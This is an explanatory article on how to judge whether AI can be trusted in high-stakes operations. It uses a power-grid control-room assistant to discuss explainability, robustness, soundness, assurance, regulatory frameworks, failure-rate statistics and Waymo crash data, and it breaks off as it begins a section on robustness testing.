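# Criteria for trusting AI in high-stakes operations: explainability, assurance, soundness and robustness

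## The decision to be made and the four criteria

Organisations that run hospitals, aircraft, power grids, nuclear sites and military operations have to decide which tasks to give to artificial intelligence (AI), which to keep for people and which to share. Engineers call this function allocation. In everyday work, the decision depends mostly on capability, which is how well a system does a task on average, usually measured by a test score or success rate. In high-stakes operations, a single error can cause death, grave injury or irreversible damage, and an average is a poor guide to single errors. Whoever approves an AI for such work therefore has to consider four further criteria. Explainability is whether the person using the system can find out why it gave an output. Robustness is whether the system keeps working when conditions change. Soundness is whether the methods and arguments used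 to declare it safe should be believed. Assurance is how much confidence the evidence justifies in claims about the other three.

A power grid control room is a practical example of this decision. Its engineers have to keep the current in every line under a limit, because a line that carries too much current heats up and protective equipment then disconnects it. The power moves to other lines, which may also overload. According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), engineers can respond to an overload by opening and closing breakers to reroute power, ordering generators to produce more or less, limiting consumption or drawing on batteries. They currently look for a remedy by hand, relying on experience, and check it in a simulator.

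Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, propose an AI assistant that would recommend such actions in real time and learn from the operators' responses. A prototype screen shows an alert about an overload on one line, next to two possible remedies: switching a substation to a different scheme or cutting one generator's output by three megawatts.

Someone then has to decide quickly. Every action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect, so the choice of action also determines how long a person has to check it. Suppose that protective equipment will disconnect the line in 20 minutes. A generator that needs 12 minutes to reduce its output leaves the operator 8 minutes to think, while a switching action that needs 2 minutes leaves 18.

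The control room could give the assistant more or less authority. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), who work in the same European research project, distinguish three arrangements for electricity, rail and air traffic: AI that assists a human, a hybrid in which human and AI learn from each other, and autonomous AI under human supervision. With an assisting AI, the engineer still runs the simulator and gives the switching order. An autonomous AI gives the order itself while the engineer watches, ready to step in. Mussi and colleagues want final decisions to stay under human supervision, but concede that how far this is feasible remains an open question.

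The answer can differ between industries. On the railways, as Mussi and colleagues point out, a rescheduling decision cannot create a dangerous situation, because the signalling works independently of whoever or whatever made the decision. A poor decision makes trains late. A grid has protective equipment too, but it works by disconnecting lines, which can cause a local overload to spread.

### From Fitts's list to stages of automation

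The first systematic answer to which tasks should go to people and which to machines came from air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation, which included a list of eleven things that either people or machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints it in full. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

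The ten authors wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would one day build, and they recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter as well as performance. A literal reading, that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator, omits these cautions.

The caution was justified, because the 1951 report held that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, and machine learning now routinely generalises from examples. Mussi and colleagues now list large datasets and finding patterns in them as strengths of AI, and context, ethical reasoning and novel situations as strengths of people. Judgement stays with the human, as it did in 1951. Such a list describes abilities at one point in time, so a control room that uses it to allocate tasks will have to allocate them again when the next model arrives.

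De Winter and Dodou collect critics' objections that updating the list would not fix. The list doesn't cover tasks that neither party does well, or that both do equally well. It also assigns each task permanently to one party, although either might do it at different times. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on safety and automation, rejected the exercise altogether in 2002. They attacked the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a piece of work without changing anything else. In their view, automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected. For example, an engineer who no longer searches for remedies to an overload gets less practice at it, and may also become worse at judging the assistant's remedies.

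Defenders of the list reply that the critics' alternative, designing people and machines as a team, gives an engineer no way to decide whether to automate a given function. They are right on that narrow point, because somebody has to specify whether a person or a machine sends the command to the breaker. But the critics are right about what happens after that decision, and a useful method has to account for both points.

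Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered such a method in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the control room, sensors and software might collect the measurements and breaker positions, the AI might forecast the overload and rank the remedies, and an engineer might choose one and send the command.

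They also judged a design first by its effects on the human, rather than by comparing strengths. These effects included mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. They then considered the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. A machine that ranks remedies better than the engineer could still fail the first set of criteria if it leaves the engineer unable to notice a bad ranking.

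A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, makes a similar idea a rule. It permits automating a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance in the task. Taken strictly, the rule would exclude most autonomous systems, because they are meant to reduce human involvement. Grid operators do not have to follow it, but it is the opposite extreme from a literal reading of Fitts.

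Two recent proposals change what there is to allocate between humans and AI and what the allocation is meant to achieve. Dettling and colleagues propose breaking a job into subtasks and giving the AI only those whose purpose and workings a person can readily follow. The human sets the strategy and directs the subtasks. In their example from railway dispatching, "select the best rerouting strategy" involves too many trade-offs to hand over, but identifying the trains that a disruption affects at a given place and time is a good candidate. The grid equivalent would be an AI that lists every switching action that relieves the line, with an engineer who picks among them. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, so it is unknown whether an engineer could direct a dozen of these subtasks in eight minutes.

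In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) argue that designers should treat the ability people retain after the AI has done its part as an outcome in its own right. They write about education. In four experiments they cite, with 3,562 participants, working with generative AI improved people's immediate professional output, but the gains did not consistently last once they worked alone. This evidence is at most suggestive for a control room, because it comes from other kinds of work. Still, a grid operator that relies on returning to manual control when the assistant fails needs engineers who can still do the job by hand.

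### The four criteria in the control room

Reliability is a single entry in the 2000 model. For a system that has learned its behaviour from data, reliability needs to be divided into more specific criteria, and robustness, soundness and assurance cover most of it. Explainability belongs with the effects on the human.

**Explainability** is the degree to which a particular person can find out why a system gave an output, well enough to act on it. People in different roles need different explanations. An operator with eight minutes left wants to know which limit the switching action relieves, what the assistant assumed about demand this evening and what the action makes worse elsewhere. Mussi and colleagues think that such an operator may not need to understand the algorithm, provided that the AI's actions ensure safety. That is a large proviso, and meeting it depends on the other three criteria.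 Technical staff who configure the assistant and investigators after an accident need to know more.

An explanation can also satisfy its reader but be false. In their survey of AI agents that plan and act by themselves, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations that offer testable evidence of why an agent behaved as it did from stories that merely rationalise the result. An explanation is usually called faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. If the assistant recommends the substation scheme because operators usually accept it, but the screen gives line temperature as the reason, the operator has learned nothing useful.

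**Robustness** means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions change, whether accidentally or deliberately. On a grid, accidental changes include storms, fires, protests, late measurements and a breaker that is open but recorded as closed in the database. Deliberate changes come from attackers, who might feed the assistant false readings. No system withstands everything, so a claim of robustness must state the system's operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to be used. Al-Refai and colleagues, following a safety standard for road vehicles, add that a system should detect when it has left that domain and switch to a safe fallback. For the assistant, this could mean that it stops making recommendations and alerts the engineer early enough for them to find a remedy before the last time to decide.

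**Soundness** has three senses, and people who use the word seldom say which one they mean.

A checking method is sound if whatever it declares true is true, given its stated assumptions. Suppose a program examines each switching action and passes it only if no line would exceed its thermal limit afterwards, even with any one element of the grid out of service. If the program is sound and its model of the grid is correct, it never passes an action that breaks this rule. It may reject harmless actions, because soundness does not rule out false alarms. The guarantee covers only the rule being checked. Grids have voltage and stability limits as well as thermal ones, so a sound check of line temperature could pass an action that causes a voltage collapse. Whether the formal rule captures what people require is a separate matter, called specification fidelity.

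In logic, an argument is sound when its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. For example, someone might argue that the assistant recommended nothing dangerous last year, that next year will be the same in every way that matters, and that the assistant will therefore recommend nothing dangerous next year. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is probably false on a grid that is adding wind farms every month, so the argument is probably unsound.

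The third sense of soundness concerns a model's design. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to evaluate the "conceptual soundness" of their models, meaning the quality of the theory, data and assumptions behind them. For the grid assistant, a reviewer would ask whether the design allows for the time a switch needs before it can operate again, or whether the training data include a winter with bad ice. The design may meet these tests only in part, since conceptual soundness comes in degrees. It also guarantees nothing about any single recommendation, so it is far weaker than the soundness of a checking method. When a vendor advertises soundness, a buyer should ask which kind the vendor means.

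**Assurance** is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Some authors call it "assuredness". The other three criteria describe the assistant, its explanations or the methods for checking it, while assurance describes how justified someone is in believing those descriptions. For example, two control rooms could buy identical copies of the assistant. The first tests its copy against ten years of recorded disturbances, and the second only reads the manual. Both copies are equally robust, but only the first control room has much assurance of that.

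Evidence can also raise assurance in an unwelcome claim. After a good test programme, engineers may be highly confident that the assistant fails in ice storms. It therefore makes little sense to add a score for assurance to a score for robustness, as though a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other. It is more useful to ask, for each claim, how sure the control room may be and on what evidence.

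### Trust and trustworthiness

People's confidence in a system may differ greatly from what the evidence justifies. Trust is an attitude, in this case the operator's willingness to rely on the assistant, while trustworthiness is a set of properties of the system. Mussi and colleagues include safety, robustness, transparency, fairness and explainability among these properties.

An operator who trusts a good AI assistant too little ignores sound advice, so the grid doesn't benefit from it. One who trusts it too much may skip a manual intervention that an emergency requires, and Mussi and colleagues describe how this could let a congested line grow into a widespread outage. A control room needs trust that matches the system's actual abilities, which sometimes means lowering trust.

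Designers can therefore mistakenly focus on raising trust, which a fluent explanation or a pleasant screen may do without improving the recommendations. Mussi and colleagues argue for most of their paper that trust should rest on experience with the system and on knowledge of where it errs. Yet they also propose research on assistants that estimate an operator's stress and adapt to it, and so appear friendlier without the operator consciously noticing. Such an assistant might well lighten the workload, but it would also influence trust in a way the operator cannot inspect, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

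### What the official lists name

Control room staff will encounter regulators' and standards bodies' lists of what makes an AI system trustworthy before they read any research paper. In the United States, the usual starting point is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. The first is validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the others. The rest are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including control of harmful bias.

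Explainability is the only one of the four criteria that appears as a heading in NIST's list. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable", and NIST extends it to unanticipated uses, so a system must do more than perform well within a stated operating domain. Assurance and soundness are not on the list, but NIST effectively covers assurance under validation, adopting a definition of it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

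Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Assurance would fall under the Act's separate provisions on technical documentation and conformity assessment, which require evidence of compliance.

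European aviation comes closest to using "assurance" as engineers do. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) graded applications by how much authority the AI has and made "AI assurance" one of its main headings. This includes "learning assurance", which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system generalises and is robust. Robustness is therefore one of the properties that assurance provides confidence in.

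| Criterion | NIST framework | EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Named, with interpretability | Covered as transparency and as part of human oversight | Named |
| Assurance | Covered as validation and testing | Outside these articles: documentation, conformity assessment | Named |
| Soundness | Not named; validation comes nearest | Not named | Not a heading; verification comes nearest |
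| Robustness | Named under "valid and reliable" | Named | Named within learning assurance |

No single standard sets out these four criteria. None of the three lists has soundness as a heading, although each depends on sound methods and arguments. The lists also include criteria that the four leave out, such as fairness and privacy. These concerns matter on a grid, where an operator who limits consumption has to choose whose consumption to limit.

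The nearest match is guidance that NIST is still planning. In April 2026, Sheh and Stanley announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* that NIST would write it for operators of critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transportation according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Their concept note names explainability, robustness against attackers, and rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Its examples include systems for predicting grid-like stability problems with "verifiable performance guarantees", which amount to soundness. The note adds deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation, two long-standing requirements in control engineering that the general framework does not list as characteristics. Al-Refai and colleagues list five dimensions: safety, robustness, transparency,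 accountability, and privacy with security. They treat assurance as the workflow onto which they map all five, rather than as a dimension.

Matching the words is not enough, because their meanings must also be defined. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) found in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* that attempts to formalise trustworthy AI lack explicit, unambiguous definitions of words such as transparency. A vendor and a grid operator can both sign a contract that promises a transparent assistant and mean different things by it. They can avoid this by specifying who must be able to learn what, from which screen and in how many minutes.

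The lists do not include the numbers needed for such a claim. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and NIST leaves the measures and their exact thresholds to human judgement.

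## How much failure a task can tolerate, and what a test score can show

Control room operators have to set their own number for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and that number depends on the task. An assistant that makes one error in 1,000 attempts could draft shift reports well enough, but nobody should let it open breakers. The people who approve an AI should therefore describe the task before they look at any system's scores. Otherwise, they may adopt whatever standard the product already meets.

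### Describing the task

Managing overloads is too large a job to judge as a whole. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes splitting such work into units, each uniform enough that the same way of using and checking AI suits the whole unit. For each unit, the organisation records what the output must achieve, which inputs are valid, who or what accepts outputs, and what happens to rejected ones.

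In high-stakes work, four facts about each unit matter before anyone chooses a system: the worst outcome, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is, and whether someone can check the output. For the grid assistant, the record might look like this:

| Unit | Worst outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Can someone check the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's overloads | Engineers discover an overload late | Usually, if sensors pick it up in time | Hours | Yes, but only against the next day's measurements |
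| List switching actions that relieve an overload | The list omits the only good action | Yes, an engineer can search by hand | Minutes | Partly: a simulator can test what is on the list, but not what is missing |
| Choose an action | The overload spreads into a blackout | No | 8 to 18 minutes | Yes, for the limits that the simulator models |
| Send the command | The wrong breaker opens and a hospital loses power | The breaker closes again, but a patient may already have come to harm | Seconds | Yes, by comparing the command with the order |

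The record shows where a severe failure, meaning an error with unacceptable consequences for the operation, is possible. Evaluators have to count severe failures separately from ordinary errors. A poor forecast that engineers correct within hours is an ordinary error, but a switching action that blacks out a city is a severe failure, even if the assistant made only one such mistake all year.

A failure can be severe without damaging equipment. The FAA's guidance on certifying airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classes a failure as hazardous if it overloads the pilots so much that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately. By the same reasoning, an assistant that floods an engineer with false alarms during a storm has failed severely, even if it has not operated a breaker.

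Tan points out that outputs that take great effort to create but little to verify are good candidates for AI. A simulator can test a proposed switching action in the same way whether it came from an engineer, an AI or a random choice.

Tan tried the method on a 17-unit structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote the program that defined the part's geometry, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone used it. Established software calculated the stresses. Some of them looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer was too weak, so Tan referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them. This is a single case, run by the method's own author, but it shows that a favourable result can be unacceptable when the evidence for it is weak.

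Splitting a job into units also creates a risk. If reviewers look only at the units that the automatic checks don't cover, a requirement that belongs to no unit goes unchecked. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the units together cover the whole job.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Civil aviation ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its severity. The FAA's guidance gives these orders of magnitude:

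| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

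The last figure follows from the aim that no aircraft of a given type should ever suffer such a failure in service. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), all the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. If no such failure is to be expected in all that flying, the failure rate must be below about one in a billion hours.

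The FAA requires catastrophic failures to have a low calculated probability, but it generally considers calculation alone insufficient because the analysis is itself uncertain. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. A grid operator that adopted this rule would have to reject any design in which one wrong command from the assistant could black out a region, however rarely the assistant erred in tests.

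Factories, refineries and power stations often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that sets four safety integrity levels. For protective equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, each level limits the average probability that the equipment fails when needed. At level 1 the limit is 1 failure in 10 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows fewer than 1 in 10,000. Level 4 is the highest, and its band ends at 1 in 100,000.

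These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a system that closes two valves when pressure rises too high, and initially calculates that it reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor falls to 295 for the same equipment once the calculation allows for sensors that fail together and yearly inspections that miss some faults. Both results fall within level 2. The calculation also covers only random hardware failures, for which engineers have years of data on similar parts. A trained model can give bad advice without any hardware failing, so engineers can't use data on parts to work out how often it will do so.

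Neither source gives a target for a grid assistant, but a control room can derive one. Suppose the control room acts on 2,000 recommendations a year and its owners will accept one severe failure every 50 years. That allows one severe failure in 100,000 recommendations. If the engineer's simulator catches nine in ten dangerous recommendations, the assistant could make one dangerous recommendation in 10,000. This looser target is justified only if the simulator catches nine in ten of the particular dangerous mistakes this assistant makes.

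### How many clean trials a target needs

Suppose the assistant has the same probability p of a severe failure in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a system with failure rate p would seldom get through it by luck. At the usual 95% confidence, "seldom" means one time in 20:

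(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p, so the number of clean trials needed is about 3/p. Equally, n clean trials put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 trials |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 trials |
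| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 trials |
| 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

Tan gives the same figures for the first two rows. The last row amounts to about 340,000 years for a single machine.

The 95% means that a system with a true failure rate of p would pass the test one time in 20. The probability that a particular system that passed is safe need not be 95%, because it also depends on what engineers knew about the system beforehand.

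Under this rule, 1,000 test cases without a severe failure show only that the assistant's rate of such failures is probably below 3 in 1,000. At 2,000 recommendations a year, that could still mean up to six blackouts annually. The percentage of correct answers doesn't help, because an assistant that gets 99.5% of cases right can still cause a blackout in one of the others.

If one severe failure occurs during the test, the control room needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000 to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the vendor fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the repair might have introduced a new one.

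The trials also have to resemble the work. Bloomfield and Rushby list several demanding conditions: testers must draw cases at random from the situations the system will meet, reproduce its environment accurately and judge every result correctly. A week of winter measurements taken every two seconds contains more than 300,000 snapshots, but they are nearly copies of one another, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. The result applies only to the version tested and only while grid conditions stay the same. A vendor that updates its model every three months must therefore test it again after each update.

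### Why testing alone falls short

In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that if an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. By the same formula, being 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours takes 19,000 hours of failure-free testing.

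So if all anyone knows about an assistant in the control room is that it has made 1,000 decisions without a severe failure, the chance of a severe failure in its next 1,000 decisions, or half a year's work, is about even.

Engineers usually do know more, and Littlewood and Strigini considered whether that knowledge could make up for what testing can't show. A developer's good record helps only a little. After eight successes in eight projects, the expected chance that the ninth will succeed is nine in ten. Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Running two separately written programs and comparing them helps less than one might expect, because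 both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence improves confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

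Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they operate. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, but if a system handles one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 1.32 years. They thought this figure optimistic because slow systems usually need more time per test. But a grid assistant that advises a few times a day belongs in this group, and its target is much less strict. If simulating one overload takes a minute, 300,000 trials take 208 days on one computer or about four days on 50.

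Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With enough trials, the main doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test identifies failures correctly. If the simulator doesn't model voltage collapse, a million trials without a failure are no evidence that the assistant avoids it. Littlewood and Strigini also objected that people had read fixed numerical limits into their work. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

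Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the target for the Sizewell B reactor about 20 years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in showing that a system met such a target.

These arguments are consistent with the safety of airliners because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, nobody certifies aircraft by testing alone. Engineers examine the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults, and testing then adds to that confidence. The FAA relies on a similar process for complex systems, since it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding of the design infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by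 experiment. AI components therefore have less of the evidence needed to supplement testing.

### Choosing between two assistants

A control room is choosing between two AI assistants. System A makes an ordinary error in 0.5% of cases, such as recommending a remedy that works but costs more than necessary. System B does so in 3% of cases. Neither had a severe failure in testing, but A went through only 1,000 trials and B went through 300,000. The control room rates the harm from an ordinary error as 1 and the harm from a severe failure as 10,000.

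| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 0.5% | 3% |
| Trials without a severe failure | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Average cost per decision, using observed rates | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average cost per decision, using upper bounds | about 30 | 0.13 |

Neither system had a severe failure in testing, so a calculation from observed rates counts only ordinary errors and makes A six times cheaper. But that calculation gives 1,000 trials without a severe failure the same weight as 300,000.

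Using the upper bounds corrects for this. For A, the cost per decision could be as high as 0.005 + (0.003 × 10,000), or about 30. For B, it is at most 0.03 + (0.00001 × 10,000), or 0.13. Almost all of A's figure comes from severe failures that nobody has observed or ruled out. A's ordinary error rate is also uncertain, since five errors in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 1%, but this adds less than 0.01 to the cost.

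A could still beat B with more testing. Its cost falls below B's bound of 0.13 when 0.005 + 30,000/n is less than 0.13, which takes about 240,000 clean trials. Running these in the simulator at a minute each would take one computer 167 days. If the control room instead ran A alongside its engineers and recorded its recommendations without acting on them, the same number of trials would take 120 years.

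A may be the safer system even if the control room prefers B, because the control room cannot yet tell which is safer. A is also the better choice for tasks where the worst possible error would do less harm than about eight ordinary ones, even when the two systems are compared by their upper bounds. The control room could reasonably use A to draft tomorrow's forecast without letting it choose switching actions.

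### The price of caution

If an AI is refused, the people who do the task now will keep doing it, and they make mistakes too. Suppose that engineers working by hand cause a severe failure in 1 decision out of 10,000, or about ten in 100,000 decisions. System B, at the upper bound of its failure rate, would cause one. Rejecting B because nobody has shown a failure rate of one in a million would then lead to about nine more blackouts. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about surgery in 1993. They thought a moderately dependable robot would often reduce risk because surgery by humans was known to be quite failure-prone.

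The case for System A is weaker when it is compared with the engineers. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and System A has 1,000.

A fair comparison has to use the same cases for both sides. Tan derives a formula for an AI whose outputs must pass a check before anyone uses them, with rejected cases going to a fallback that performs as well on them as the old process would have. The increase in the share of acceptable results is at least:

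a × (h − e − g)

Here a is the share of cases in which the AI's output passes, and h is the human error rate on those same cases. The term e is the share of passed outputs that break the formal rule, and g is the share that satisfy the rule but not what people require.

Suppose that 80% of outputs pass, with e at 0.5% and g at 0.3%. If engineers err in 2% of the cases that pass, the AI raises the share of acceptable results by about one percentage point. But the check may pass mostly easy cases, in which engineers err only 0.6% of the time. The formula then gives a slightly negative number and no longer guarantees any improvement. Comparing the AI's results on easy cases with the engineers' overall error rate would hide this.

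Human error rates are often unknown as well. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. In a control room that makes 2,000 decisions a year, a severe failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces one event every five years, so even a long-serving manager has seen only a handful. Any comparison between an AI and the people it replaces is therefore likely to have gaps in the evidence on both sides.

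Using upper bounds at 95% confidence is also a policy choice, since the mathematics doesn't require it. At 50% confidence, B still comes out ahead in the comparison above, with a cost of about 0.05 against about 7 for A. A comes out ahead only if the control room lowers the level to about 0.25%. When the two records are closer, the confidence level can determine which system is chosen. If A had 200,000 clean trials, the control room would choose B at 95% confidence and A at 50%. The figure of 10,000 for a severe failure is also a value judgement.

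Public attitudes can make such judgements more cautious. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who noted that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. They infer that the cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. On Diess's figures, refusing a system ten times safer than human drivers would mean 2,880 more deaths a year than adopting it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that regulators may set lower targets for a system's early years, provided they present this as a decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

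An operating record can also replace some of the testing. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, from examining the design, that a system has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that n hours without failure then make another 10n likely, instead of only n. Testing before release needs to show only that the system will be safe for its first year, when few copies are in use. They estimate that these copies will run for perhaps 100,000 hours in total, which requires 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's operation then provides the evidence for the second. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but find it acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. But their method depends on the initial confidence in the design, which they do not think anyone can have in a machine-learning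 component alone.

### What driverless mileage shows

Driverless taxis have driven enough miles to test the case against caution. The robotaxi company Waymo has published data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
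| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from reports that US regulators require. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways. It also adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

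The percentages imply that Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three events, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, still a seventh of the human rate. A cautious regulator who judges by the upper bound would therefore reach the same conclusion as one who judges by the average.

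The evidence is thinner for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. By the 3/n rule, its 67 million miles in Los Angeles put the rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, its 8.6 million miles only put the rate below 0.35, and that limit is above the city's human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record is therefore too short to show by itself that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

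Deaths are even harder to assess, because Waymo's published category combines them with serious injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show a lower rate, Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a death, slightly more than it has driven in total. To show a rate ten times lower, it would need 3 billion miles without a death.

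The averages also hide differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars were in 12 intersection crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 241 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 34 and 57. For head-on collisions, they were 9 and 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any reported injury, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. In the other two categories, the missing human crashes probably make Waymo look worse than it is. But Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and its benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The total also combines years of driving by successive software versions.

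An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, found a smaller effect in the same direction. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the result for a single city may depend on which crashes a researcher counts.

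Together, these findings are strong evidence that refusing these cars in these cities would now cause more injuries. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles. But this record did not exist when the first car set out without a driver. Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and says it uses other methods, set out in a safety case, to judge whether its system is ready.

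A grid operator can't easily do the same. Human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark, and each crash harms a few people at most. Severe control-room failures are much rarer, and one can affect millions of people. The operator would do better to count near misses, such as dangerous recommendations that the simulator caught. These may be frequent enough to measure within months, but someone would have to investigate each one to judge whether it could have led to a blackout.

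## Testing robustness

A long run of successful trials is evidence of how well the assistant will perform only while the grid resembles the one in the test. But new wind farms open, sensors age, and attackers may learn how the assistant works. To test robustness, engineers deliberately change the conditions and measure the effect on performance.

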